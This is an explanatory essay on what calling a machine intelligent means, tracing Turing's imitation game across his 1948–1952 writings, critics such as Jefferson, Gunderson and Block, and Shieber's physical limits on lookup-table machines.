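# Public reaction to AI achievements and the limits of the Turing test as a measure of machine intelligence

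## What does it mean to call a machine intelligent?

Machine intelligence has no agreed definition. Since the 1950s engineers have built programs that do things people once thought only a human mind could do, such as playing chess or holding a conversation. Each success has started much the same argument, with some observers saying that the machine has shown intelligence and others that it has only done a lot of calculation. The argument resumed in November 2026 with headlines such as Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026). Much of the disagreement arises because people use the word "intelligence" to answer different questions.

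A modern chess program beats every human player but can do nothing else, not even explain its moves in plain words. A chatbot can pass for a person. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) asked people to exchange text messages with a human and a machine at the same time and then say which was the human. When the researchers instructed GPT-4.5, a language model made by OpenAI, to play an introverted young person who uses slang, people picked it as the human 73% of the time.

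The chess program is better than anyone at chess, and the only dispute is whether that amounts to intelligence. The chatbot's result is harder to describe. Over five minutes, it imitated a person well enough that strangers tended to pick it as the human over the real person. But they made small talk in 61% of the games and asked questions about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Benjamin Bergen's own view, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, is that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

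### Five questions behind one word

Someone who watches a machine succeed can ask at least five things about it:

1. Can it do the task?
2. Can it do other tasks?
3. How does it do them?
4. Does it understand what it is doing?
5. Is it conscious?

People who call a machine intelligent may mean that it can do a task, that it does the task by the right process, or that it is conscious, and they slide between these meanings without noticing. In 1949 the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson refused to agree that "machine equals brain" until a machine could write a sonnet or a concerto out of thoughts and emotions it had felt, and know that it had written it. The British mathematician Alan Turing quoted the passage in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) as an objection to his own views. Jefferson's demand combines a task (writing the sonnet), a process (it must not come from "the chance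 fall of symbols") and consciousness. Writing fine sonnets would meet only the first requirement, so Jefferson could still refuse to call the machine equal to a brain. Turing admitted that consciousness was mysterious, but he did not think anyone had to solve the mystery before asking how well a machine could play his imitation game.

Most of what follows concerns task performance, generality and process, and how observers judge them. Understanding and consciousness appear where people use them as reasons for calling a machine intelligent or not.

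The word "intelligent" is ambiguous in another way. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block points out that in discussions of Turing's proposal, it means something like having thought or reason at all, rather than being more intelligent than someone else. A machine can easily be intelligent in one sense but not the other. A pocket calculator is better at long division than any schoolchild, but nobody concludes that it thinks.

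### Doing the task, and doing other tasks

It is usually easy to tell whether a machine can do a task, but a single result can mislead. Block observes that a system may pass a test by accident or fail it for reasons unrelated to its abilities. He therefore distinguishes a result from the disposition to produce such results, and that disposition from the capacity, which a system may have without using. For example, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when researchers told it to play the slang-using character, but 36% of the time when they told it only to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it some background on the game. The model was the same in both cases, so the lower figure did not mark the limit of what it could do, and the higher one depended partly on the instructions people had written.

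A *narrow skill* is an ability at one task or family of tasks, and it does not imply ability at any others. *General ability* is the capacity to do well on many tasks, including ones that nobody prepared the machine for. Those unprepared tasks matter most. Jones and Bergen describe a common worry that high scores on AI benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions on which developers score their models, may reflect memory or a shortcut because the questions are narrow and do not change. A high score would then be weak evidence of how the model will do on a new problem.

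Among people, narrow skill is decent evidence of general ability. A chess master can also read a map, apologise and learn to cook. The same inference has often failed for machines. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis recalled that Douglas Hofstadter had speculated in that 1979 book that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. Hofstadter thought the programs that could do it would be "programs of general intelligence", as moody as people, and that one might turn down a game because it was bored and would rather talk about poetry. In 1997 Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov without having general intelligence. Hofstadter had wrongly inferred from the human case that chess at that level must draw on everything else a mind can do.

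Turing described the opposite mistake. A person who has seen thousands of machines notices that each is "designed for a very limited purpose" and useless for anything slightly different, and concludes that all machines must be like that. Turing thought this was a bad induction from a small sample. A digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any machine of a very wide class if someone writes the right program for it. This generality belongs to the hardware, however, and is easy to achieve. A laptop that runs a chess program will also run a spreadsheet, but this does not make the chess program any less narrow. The interesting question is how much one program can do without a programmer writing a new one.

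### How the machine does it

*Brute-force search* means solving a problem by checking very many possibilities rather than selecting a few promising ones. In a typical chess position, a player has roughly 35 legal moves. To look six moves ahead, three for each side, a program that checked everything would have to examine 35 to the sixth power, or about 1.8 billion, sequences. A person who seriously considers three moves at each turn examines 3 to the sixth power, or 729. The person can consider so few only because experience lets them rule out the rest, and many observers mean this ability when they speak of insight. The distinction is less sharp in practice, since chess programs skip sequences that cannot affect the result and use a scoring rule to judge the positions where they stop looking.

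An observer can judge a machine's intelligence by its behaviour alone, meaning what it does and what it would do in other circumstances, or can also take into account the inner process that produces the behaviour. The philosopher Michael Dummett, whom Block quotes, leaned towards behaviour. He wrote in 1976 that if a robot behaved in just the ways essential to a speaker of a language, we would have as much right to credit it with implicit knowledge of meaning as we have with a human speaker, however different its mechanism. Block defends the other view, which he calls psychologism. It holds that two systems could respond identically to everything that anyone did or might have done to them, and yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not at all, because they process information differently.

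Block argues that this view, though it can sound parochial, does not limit intelligence to beings with brains like ours. He imagines Martians who write for our journals and make films that we enjoy. Psychologists then find that Martian minds work quite differently from human ones, much as two engineers might design programs that do the same job in different ways. To draw inferences from English sentences, for example, one engineer might write rules that apply to the English directly. The other might have the program first translate the English into an artificial language whose sentences show their logical form openly, which makes the rules simpler but requires more computation. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call the Martians unintelligent because of such a difference. He claims that some processes disqualify a system, but that a process does not do so just because it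 is unfamiliar.

Block imagines a machine that answers questions as an intelligent person would but that, he thinks, plainly has no intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to him, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. The dispute is over whether the process matters in itself or only as evidence of how a system would behave in untested cases. Both sides have reason to examine the process. Brute-force search works where a program can list the possible moves and check with little computation whether it has won, so anyone who knows that a chess program wins this way can tell without further testing that it will not help draft a will.

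### Understanding and consciousness

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) distinguished two claims about computers that simulate human thought. "Weak" AI is the claim that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, because it lets researchers state hypotheses exactly and test them. "Strong" AI is the claim that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind. Good performance alone does not decide between them, because a supporter of weak AI can accept every result a machine produces and still deny that it understands any of them, just as a parrot may pronounce a sentence perfectly without understanding it.

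Consciousness is a separate question from understanding and concerns felt experience, or whether there is anything it is like to be the machine. Philosophers disagree about whether something could understand without being conscious. In practice, both questions give people grounds for refusing to call a machine intelligent, since they can object that it "doesn't really understand" however well it scores.

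### Two opposite mistakes

Block thought that human judges could be "unfairly chauvinist" and reject an intelligent machine because its thinking seems machine-like, or "overly liberal" and accept a mindless but cleverly engineered one.

The *ELIZA effect* is the tendency to attribute understanding or feeling to a program on slight evidence. It is named after ELIZA, a 1960s program by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA works mostly by looking for key words, which its script ranks. If someone types that their father is afraid of everybody, the program finds "father", which outranks "everybody", and prints a stock question about fathers. If it finds no key word, it may return to an earlier remark and ask whether it is connected to what the person just said, which looks a lot like attentiveness. Block reports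 that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private.

People sometimes mistake ELIZA for a person for reasons other than the ELIZA effect. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, participants judged ELIZA, rather than the real person, to be the human 23% of the time. Some chose it because it did not fit their idea of a modern AI, including one who reasoned that an AI would not be so rude.

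The *AI effect* is the tendency to stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Turing described something similar in 1950. He wrote that claiming a machine could do some supposedly human thing, and then describing the method, makes little impression because people think any mechanical method must be "really rather base". Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, wrote that once a program is explained in plain language, "its magic crumbles away". The observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. Weizenbaum wanted his readers to reassess ELIZA in the same way.

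People are sometimes right to think less of a program once it has been explained, as Joseph Weizenbaum wanted them to do with ELIZA. His explanation showed that the program responds to key words and has almost nothing that tracks what a conversation is about, which is a good reason for a low opinion of it. But the fact that someone can explain a program is not enough to justify a low opinion. If neuroscientists one day worked out, step by step, how a mathematician arrives at a proof, nobody would conclude that she had not been thinking.

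A person who decided after 1997 that chess had never needed intelligence, simply because a machine had won, was showing the AI effect. But a person who looked at how the machine won and concluded that search is enough to play chess well, whatever humans use to play it, had learned something about chess. The two can be hard to tell apart, since both say "it's only calculation". The same person may also underrate one machine and overrate another, for example by dismissing a chess program as mere arithmetic and then confiding their troubles to a chatbot.

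Five achievements supply much of the evidence about how people make these judgements:

- **1966:** Weizenbaum publishes ELIZA, and some of its users treat it as a sympathetic listener.
- **1997:** Deep Blue beats Kasparov, the reigning world chess champion, in a six-game match.
- **2016:** AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beats Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go.
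- **May 2026:** Jones and Bergen publish their three-party test, in which people pick GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they pick the real one.
- **November 2026:** The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude, an AI model from the company Anthropic, prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers, in what MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes as roughly 17 million lines of code.

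## What did Turing propose, and why?

Turing described a test of machine intelligence three times, in 1948, 1950 and 1952, and changed the rules each time. Most people know only the 1950 version, which on its own looks like a contest with a scoring rule, and many critics have read it that way. The other two texts, and a quarrel in Manchester shortly before the 1950 paper, help clarify his purpose.

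### Chess in 1948

Turing wrote "Intelligent Machinery" for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which had hired him after the war to design a computer. The report went unpublished until the late 1960s, well after his death. Near the end he described an experiment with three men. A and C are "rather poor chess players". B operates a "paper machine", working out each move by following written instructions as a computer would follow a program. C plays from another room against either A or the paper machine, and only the moves pass between the rooms. Turing thought that C might find it quite difficult to tell which opponent he had, and added that he had tried a less tidy version himself.

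A simple explanation for why the human players should be poor ones is that Turing's paper machine played only "not very bad" chess, so nobody would have mistaken it for a strong player. Temtsin and Bartneck (2026), in *Turing's First Imitation Game*, offer a more complicated reason, which Turing himself did not give. They cite research showing that weaker players depend more on searching through possible moves, while stronger ones recognise familiar positions. A poor player therefore chooses moves more as a machine does, and they suggest that the game shows when people resemble machines as well as when machines resemble people.

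In the report's closing section, "Intelligence as an Emotional Concept", Turing wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. By "emotional" he meant that the observer's reaction helps to decide whether we apply the word "intelligent". If we can explain and predict something's behaviour, we are little tempted to think it intelligent. Two people can therefore disagree about the same object because one of them has found out its rules. In the chess game, for example, C sees only the moves and may think his opponent has a mind, while B has the instructions in front of him.

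### The critics of 1949

In a 1947 lecture, Turing said that we want a machine that can learn from experience. Several eminent people thought he was claiming far too much for computers. *Can machines think?*, Bernardo Gonçalves's study of this dispute, argues that the 1950 paper was essentially a reply to three of them. The physicist Douglas Hartree wrote in a 1949 book that the designer and the operator have to do all the thinking beforehand. On 9 June 1949, Geoffrey Jefferson gave the lecture in which he demanded a sonnet written from felt emotion. According to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, Turing replied in the London *Times* that researchers would try to find out how far the machine could think for itself, which was not his laboratory's official purpose.

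The third critic was Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher who helped to chair two discussions on minds and machines at the University of Manchester that autumn. Notes of the meeting on 27 October survive as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*. Polanyi argued that one can specify a machine completely but not a mind. Turing answered that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has yet specified it, and that it would be impossible to find out what program had been put into even quite a simple machine. Jefferson asked whether human beings go back over their steps when they reach a contradiction, as Turing had said a machine could. Turing said that mathematicians do.

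Until these arguments, Turing had been content with chess as a first test of machine intelligence. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) argues that he accepted a harder test because his opponents wanted one. Jefferson and Polanyi were unimpressed by chess because it has fixed rules, and they regarded language as the real mark of thought. The timing supports this account, as does the 1950 paper, in which Turing quotes Jefferson and answers him with a conversation about a sonnet. But the account may overstate how sudden the change was. In 1946 a newspaper reported that Turing foresaw a time, perhaps thirty years off, when asking a machine a question would be as easy as asking a man. He also didn't abandon chess. At the end of the 1950 paper, he still recommended it as one of two places to start, along with teaching a machine English.

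### The imitation game of 1950

Turing opened the paper with the question "Can machines think?" He declined to answer it by defining the words according to ordinary usage, because that would mean settling the question with an opinion poll, which he called absurd. Instead, he replaced the question with one about a game.

Three people play the game: a man, a woman and an interrogator, who sits in a separate room and knows the other two only as X and Y. The interrogator has to say which is the man. The players type their answers so that their voices do not give them away. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and if asked about his hair, he might describe nine-inch strands. The woman tries to help, probably by telling the truth, but if she says that she is the woman, the man can say so too.

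Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as when a man and a woman play. The philosopher Jack Copeland points out in his introduction to Turing's paper that the man-woman game therefore sets the standard for scoring. If interrogators guessed wrong in, say, 40% of man-woman games, a machine would do well if they also guessed wrong in about 40% of its games.

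Some readers have concluded that the machine has to pass for a woman. But later in the paper Turing gives the other part to a man, and in 1952 he said that the machine must pretend to be a man. Copeland thinks he meant a human being of either sex. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, takes the variations more seriously and finds four pairings: a man against a woman, a machine against a woman, a machine against a man, and one machine against another. He also suggests that Turing used the parlour game to answer Jefferson, who thought that sex hormones drive male and female behaviour. Jefferson had imagined placing a mechanical turtle beside a real one and expected the real turtle to expose it. A man who could answer convincingly as a woman would challenge that view. The evidence is circumstantial, since Turing never mentions the turtles in the paper.

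In Turing's account, typed conversation has the advantage of separating intellectual abilities from physical ones, so that a machine does not lose for being unable to "shine in beauty competitions", just as a man should not lose for being slower than an aeroplane. It also lets the interrogator bring up almost any subject. In one of his examples, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is wrong by 100. Turing does not mention the error there, but later says that a machine playing the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would give it away.

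Turing admitted that this makes the game unfair to machines. A man who tried to pass for a machine would fail at once because he is slow at arithmetic, and a machine might likewise fail because its thinking is very different from a person's. Turing called this objection very strong, but replied only that it need not trouble us if a machine can nevertheless play the game well. Failing the game would therefore prove little about whether a machine can think, although success would still count in its favour.

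### A forecast, and how Turing hoped to reach it

Turing believed that in about fifty years, or by about 2000, it would be possible to program computers to play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He expected these computers to have a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits, or about 125 megabytes, some 6,000 times that of the Manchester computer he was using.

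This sentence is a prediction, though people often treat it as the rule for passing. Turing introduced it with "I believe" and defended it as a conjecture that might suggest useful research. An interrogator who is right 70% of the time is well above the 50% that guessing would give. In the three-party test, Turing was forecasting that the machine would win at least 30% of the time, while the standard he had set was the interrogator's error rate in the game between a man and a woman. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recalls that in 1952 he expected it to take "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. He may have grown more cautious in two years, but a simpler explanation is that he was talking about two different achievements, a partial success in five minutes and a machine that could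 survive any questioning.

In the same paragraph, Turing also predicted that by the end of the century, educated opinion and the use of words would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Gonçalves reads the two predictions as one belief stated twice, with the percentages as a rough illustration of the change in how people talk.

Turing expected programming to be the main difficulty. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people would need fifty years to finish the job, even if they discarded none of their work. He preferred to write a simple program that resembled a child's mind and then educate it, partly with rewards and punishments. Its teacher would often not know exactly what was happening inside it.

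### Nine objections

Nearly half of the paper consists of objections to the idea that machines could think, with Turing's replies:

1. **Theological:** thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God has given to people but not to machines.
2. **"Heads in the sand":** thinking machines would be dreadful, so let us hope that they are impossible.
3. **Mathematical:** Gödel's theorem and related results show that any machine must fail on some questions, and the human mind supposedly has no such limit.
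4. **Consciousness:** a machine that feels nothing does not think, whatever it writes.
5. **Various disabilities:** a machine will never fall in love, make mistakes, enjoy strawberries and cream, and so on.
6. **Lady Lovelace's:** a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do.
7. **Continuity in the nervous system:** nerves respond by degrees, so a machine that moves in separate steps cannot mimic them.
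8. **Informality of behaviour:** no set of rules covers everything a person might do, so people are not machines.
9. **Extra-sensory perception:** a telepathic human witness could guess hidden cards better than a computer and so reveal which was which.

Turing's replies are uneven. He answered the mathematical objection by saying that nobody had proved the human intellect free of such limits. He took telepathy surprisingly seriously, called the statistical evidence for it overwhelming, and proposed putting the players in a "telepathy-proof room". His answer to the eighth objection continues the October argument with Polanyi. He argued that people could rule out complete laws of human behaviour only if a thorough search would have found them. To show that such a search could fail, he described a small program he had put on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with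 another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next.

### Jefferson's objection and Turing's reply

Besides demanding the sonnet, Jefferson had said in his lecture that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief "when its valves fuse", or be charmed by sex. He dismissed artificially signalling such feelings as "an easy contrivance". Turing saw that Jefferson's argument amounted to rejecting his test, because a machine could play the game perfectly and still feel nothing.

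Turing replied that, on the extreme form of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine and feel oneself thinking. By the same reasoning, the only way to know that another man thinks is to be that man. This is solipsism, the position that one can be sure only of one's own mind. Turing allowed that it might be the most logical view to hold, but said that it makes discussion difficult. People usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks" instead of arguing the point forever. He was sure that Jefferson did not want to be a solipsist.

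Turing then pointed out that examiners already use a version of his game, without the second witness, when they question a student aloud to find out whether the student understands something or has learnt it parrot-fashion. He imagined examining the author of a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness says that it wouldn't scan. The witness agrees that "a winter's day" would scan, but says nobody wants to be compared to one. The interrogator objects that Christmas is a winter's day and that Dickens's jolly Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison. The witness answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, rather than a special one like Christmas. Turing did not think Jefferson would call a machine that kept this up an easy contrivance, which he took to mean something like a recording of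 a person reading a sonnet. He expected most supporters of the objection to give it up rather than become solipsists.

Turing's reply is strong against anyone who demands certainty about other minds, but weaker against someone who only wants good reasons. People can judge each other by more than conversation, since they have similar brains and bodies and grew up in similar ways. Jefferson could therefore have extended the polite convention to people but not to machines without becoming a solipsist. The imagined examination also tests whether the witness understands the poem, whereas Jefferson had asked whether a machine felt anything.

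### Radio talks and a jury

In about 1951, in a lecture to a Manchester group called the 51 Society, Turing returned to the idea of educating a machine. He warned that it would be easy to arrange the machine's experiences so that they automatically built up a structure its makers had already planned. He called this "a gross form of cheating", almost like hiding a man inside. Gonçalves's 2025 essay places the remark in a BBC talk, but his earlier footnote traces it to the typescript of the lecture. In the BBC talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), Turing defended the view that it is "not altogether unreasonable" to describe digital computers as brains.

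In 1952 the BBC brought Turing together with Jefferson, the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite for *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* Turing described another version of his test, in which a jury of people who are not experts on machines questions one hidden party at a time, sometimes a man and sometimes a machine. The jurors judge many times and some of the hidden parties are human, so they cannot simply answer "machine" every time. They may ask anything, and the machine may use "all sorts of tricks" to seem more human. IEEE Spectrum reports that about 100,000 people listened, and that several of those the BBC polled complained that the speakers had never defined thinking.

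Turing's permission to use tricks seems to conflict with his warning about cheating. They are consistent if a machine may pretend to be human as long as it has learnt to converse and its makers have not written the conversation for it, though Turing never put it that way. Gonçalves goes further, arguing that a machine specially prepared for the test is not a valid player, and that nobody has therefore ever run a real Turing test. This is hard to reconcile with the 1950 paper, in which Turing refers to a machine "programmed for playing the game" and describes the mistakes it would make to confuse the interrogator.

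### Four ways to read the test

Turing's own statements show that he was not defining intelligence as success in his game, although many readers have thought he was. His biographer Andrew Hodges called the test an operational definition, meaning one that fixes a word by a procedure, as a chemist might define an acid by its effect on litmus paper. Turing did say that the new questions "replace" the old one, and he described the game as a criterion for thinking. But he allowed in 1950 that a machine might think and still fail, which would be impossible if passing were the definition of thinking. Copeland compares breathing, which is enough to show that someone is alive, although a person can be alive without breathing unaided. In 1952 Turing said, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking," and suggested calling the machines that pass "Grade A" machines, to avoid begging the question.

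James Moor, a philosopher, argued in a 1976 article, "An Analysis of the Turing Test", that passing the test would be good inductive evidence of thinking. It would make the conclusion probable, though further evidence could overturn it. Turing's comparison with an oral examination supports this, because an examiner infers understanding from a run of good answers and may later find that the student cheated. But Turing called the question whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and it is odd to collect evidence on a meaningless question. He did concede a page earlier that one could not abandon it altogether. He also wrote that the only satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and "doing the experiment described", but he was referring to his pair of predictions.

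Gonçalves reads the game as a thought experiment within an argument about what digital computers can do. He notes that Turing spends about three pages on the proposal, six on how computers work and more than eighteen on objections and learning machines. The players change from one passage to the next, and Turing never says how many interrogators a trial would need. Turing declines to try the experiment straight away because he is asking whether there are "imaginable computers" that would do well. His friend Robin Gandy recalled that Turing intended the paper "not so much as a penetrating contribution to philosophy but as propaganda", and read passages aloud with a giggle. Gonçalves's reading explains the shape of the paper better than any other. Still, Turing had tried the chess version, and by 1952 he was working out how to keep a jury honest, so he probably thought of the game as something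 people might one day play.

Proudfoot starts from the 1948 remark about emotional concepts, which she takes to mean that intelligence depends partly on how observers respond, much as some philosophers say that being red is partly a matter of looking red to normal people in normal light. On her reading, a computer is intelligent if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in a game with no restrictions on subject. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, which agrees with the 1950 concession. In 1948 Turing introduced the chess game as an experiment "on these lines", straight after the remark about the observer's state of mind. Proudfoot can also explain why all three versions depend on an observer's mistakes, when giving the machine a list of problems and marking the answers would have been simpler.

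The 1948 passage could instead be a warning that observers are unreliable, since Turing writes of a "temptation to imagine intelligence". Proudfoot replies that the imitation game would then make no sense, because the machine succeeds precisely when an observer does imagine intelligence in it. But someone who thinks that conversation reveals a mind could also use human judges, simply to detect it, and the 1950 paper never repeats the phrase "emotional concept". Proudfoot's reading also depends heavily on who does the judging. Turing wanted average interrogators, and in 1952 he kept experts on machines off the jury, although a person who has worked out a program's rules may know best whether it is intelligent.

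## Can a machine pass the test without being intelligent?

Turing claimed only that success in the imitation game would count in a machine's favour, and he allowed that a machine might think and still lose. Some philosophers have described things that would win without thinking, and others have objected that the game excludes any intelligence unlike our own. Most of them wrote when no machine could hold a long conversation, so they had to invent their examples.

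### A box of rocks

"The Imitation Game", a 1964 article by the philosopher Keith Gunderson, parodies Turing's game. An interrogator puts a foot through a hole in a wall, someone on the other side steps on it, and the interrogator tries to tell whether it was a man or a woman. Gunderson then replaces the person with a box of rocks that has an electric eye. When a foot breaks the beam, the box drops a rock on it. If the rocks are well chosen, the interrogator will guess wrong as often as before, but nobody would conclude that rocks can imitate people, because whether something counts as imitating depends partly on how it gets the result. Gunderson also recalled the legend of John Henry, the railway worker who raced a steam drill. The drill outlasted him, which showed that digging a tunnel doesn't take muscles, but not that the drill had muscles.

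Gunderson also objected that the test is too narrow, because playing the imitation game is only one of the many activities that count as thinking. He compared Turing to a salesman who calls a vacuum cleaner "all-purpose" and then shows only that it picks up dust.

But the rock box does only one thing, while Turing's interrogator may ask about anything. In his 1976 article, James Moor argued that conversation lets an interrogator test, directly or indirectly, almost everything that people treat as evidence of thinking, and that the game gives the interrogator a reason to test rigorously.

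Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, made a similar case in "Can Machines Think?" (1985). He compared the test to a quick check of a city's greatness, based on whether a visitor could, on a randomly chosen day, hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt, watch professional sport and eat quenelles de brochet à la Nantua, a French fish dish, for lunch. Those things don't make a city great, but a city that has them will almost certainly have thousands of others. Dennett thought that holding one's own in unrestricted conversation was the same kind of sign. He added that Great Falls, Montana, could pass his check quite cheaply by hiring some musicians, a few basketball players and a quenelle chef, and renting a Rembrandt. The check therefore works only if nobody has prepared for it. Preparing for an open conversation looks hopeless, because the interrogator can always ask something the machine's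 designers didn't anticipate.

### Preparing for every question

Ned Block asked what would follow if the programmers did prepare for every possible conversation. People can type only so much in an hour, so a one-hour test has a finite, though enormous, number of possible conversations. Block calls the ones in which one party's remarks make sense throughout "sensible strings" and imagines a large, clever, well-funded team writing them all down. To keep the personality consistent, the team might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

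The machine can then be very simple. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The interrogator types C, and the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. Because there is a suitable string for anything the interrogator types, the machine can reply sensibly throughout any hour-long conversation, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

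Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, two founders of computer science, had described such a machine in 1956 as an objection to Turing. Block's version is harder to rebut because he first fixes two weaknesses in the test. He supposes that someone can define a sensible reply without relying on human judges, and he requires the capacity to give such replies, so that a machine can't pass by luck. His machine still passes, so if it isn't intelligent, the capacity to give sensible replies isn't enough to make a system intelligent.

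Block rejects the reply that every program borrows its intelligence from its programmers. He argues that if a machine learns and solves problems by general methods, its successes are its own, just as a child's are, even though parents put a lot into the child. But if the look-up machine makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of that pun for that very conversation. Block also describes a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but is only passing each one's moves on to the other.

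Computer scientist Drew McDermott thinks the way Block tells his story makes it more persuasive. In *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014), he insists that the table be complete, without vague tricks to fill the gaps, and that nobody produce it by acting out the replies. With Aunt Bertha's replies, a good deal of thinking went into the table, so a reader may sense intelligence somewhere but decline to attribute it to the machine. Block had already argued that even if the tapes had come into being through a cosmic accident, with no aunt or programmers, the machine would still only match and copy.

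Ned Block argues that a machine could pass the test by looking up stored replies and still not be intelligent. He says it would lack "richness" of information processing, but admits that he cannot say what that richness is. This doesn't weaken his refutation of the test, because someone can reject a definition of life that counts paper clips as living without having a better definition. But an examiner is left with little to go on when a real machine passes and its workings are neither as simple as a lookup table nor much like a brain.

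### How large would the table have to be?

Block roughly estimated the number of possible strings of sentences. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. Block supposed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and that an hour's test takes a hundred sentences. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

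A better count uses Shannon's measurements of how predictable English is. Given the preceding text, each character carries only about one bit of information, so it roughly doubles the number of likely texts. Four hundred characters, or roughly eighty words, therefore allow about 2⁴⁰⁰ likely texts, or about 10¹²⁰.

Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, compared such numbers with the storage that physics allows in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). For a deliberately generous limit, he assumed that one bit could fit into the smallest volume that quantum theory recognises, a cube with sides of about 10⁻³⁵ metres, and that the whole accessible universe was available. He arrived at 10¹⁸⁴ bits and rounded it up to 10²⁰⁰. A more realistic limit comes from the holographic principle in the theory of gravity, by which the information a region can hold depends on its surface area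 rather than its volume. That gives about 10¹²⁰ bits. A complete table needs at least one entry for everything the interrogator might type, so the storage available sets the longest conversation it can cover:

| Storage for the table | Bits | Interrogator's text covered | Time at 200 spoken words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion 16-bit numbers | about 10¹³ | 44 characters | 3 seconds |
| The universe, by surface area | 10¹²⁰ | 400 characters | 24 seconds |
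| The universe, by volume | 10²⁰⁰ | 670 characters | 40 seconds |
| A thousand powers of ten more | 10¹²⁰⁰ | 4,000 characters | 4 minutes |

Even a mistake of a thousand orders of magnitude about the size of the universe would buy the table only a few minutes.

Shieber's sequel, *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), accounts for the time light needs to reach a stored reply and return, since a table that fills the universe is no use if the answer is billions of light years away. The limit then falls to about 27 seconds, or 18 if storage depends on surface area, and no longer depends on the universe's size or age. For a machine a mile in radius that packed a trillion bits into each cubic centimetre, the limit would be less than six seconds.

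A finite test samples only a few conversations, so Shieber also needed a way to infer the machine's capacity from them. He borrowed one from interactive proofs, in which one party convinces another by answering questions chosen partly at random. Suppose someone claims to know that two large, tangled networks have different patterns of connections. A doubter secretly picks one, scrambles its layout and asks which it was. If the patterns are the same, the person can only guess, and will be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

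Shieber supposes that a machine has the general capacity to reply sensibly if it would do so in at least half of all possible conversations, and that it passes the Turing test if it does so in at least 75% of a random sample. The chance that a machine without the capacity passes is then less than e^(−k/16), where k is the number of conversations in the sample. This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 140 million for 300, although Shieber gives the latter as 1 in 10¹⁰.

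Some of his assumptions favor his argument more than others. He counts words at the speed of speech, but people in a Turing test type. At forty words a minute, an interrogator would need two minutes to type eighty words, and would spend much of the test reading. A five-minute typed test might therefore only just exceed what a table the size of the universe could cover. This hardly matters for machines that anyone could build, since even a large amount of real storage covers only a sentence or two. The assumption of random sampling matters more, because interrogators ask what people usually ask, and Jones and Bergen's mostly made small talk. A machine prepared only for small talk could do well with them and still fail most possible conversations.

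Block replied in 1981 to the charge that his machine is too large to exist. He argued that it need only be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and one conceivable exception refutes a definition. He also suggested that matter somewhere might be infinitely divisible, so that the tapes could fit inside a head. Shieber answers that the surface-area limit holds however finely matter divides, but he accepts the point about logic and concludes that "Block is right, yet Dennett may be too". Block's objection therefore holds against a definition of intelligence, but someone deciding what to believe about an actual machine that has passed can ignore the complete table, because it is too implausible an explanation of the result.

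Dennett raised a related objection to Block at a conference in 1978. He proposed defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, the runaway growth in work that makes the table impractical. Block answered that this conceded his point, since it is a condition on a system's internal processing. He added that if a system need only postpone the explosion for long enough, a cleverly compressed version of his machine might qualify. If it must avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, because nobody knows whether human brains avoid it.

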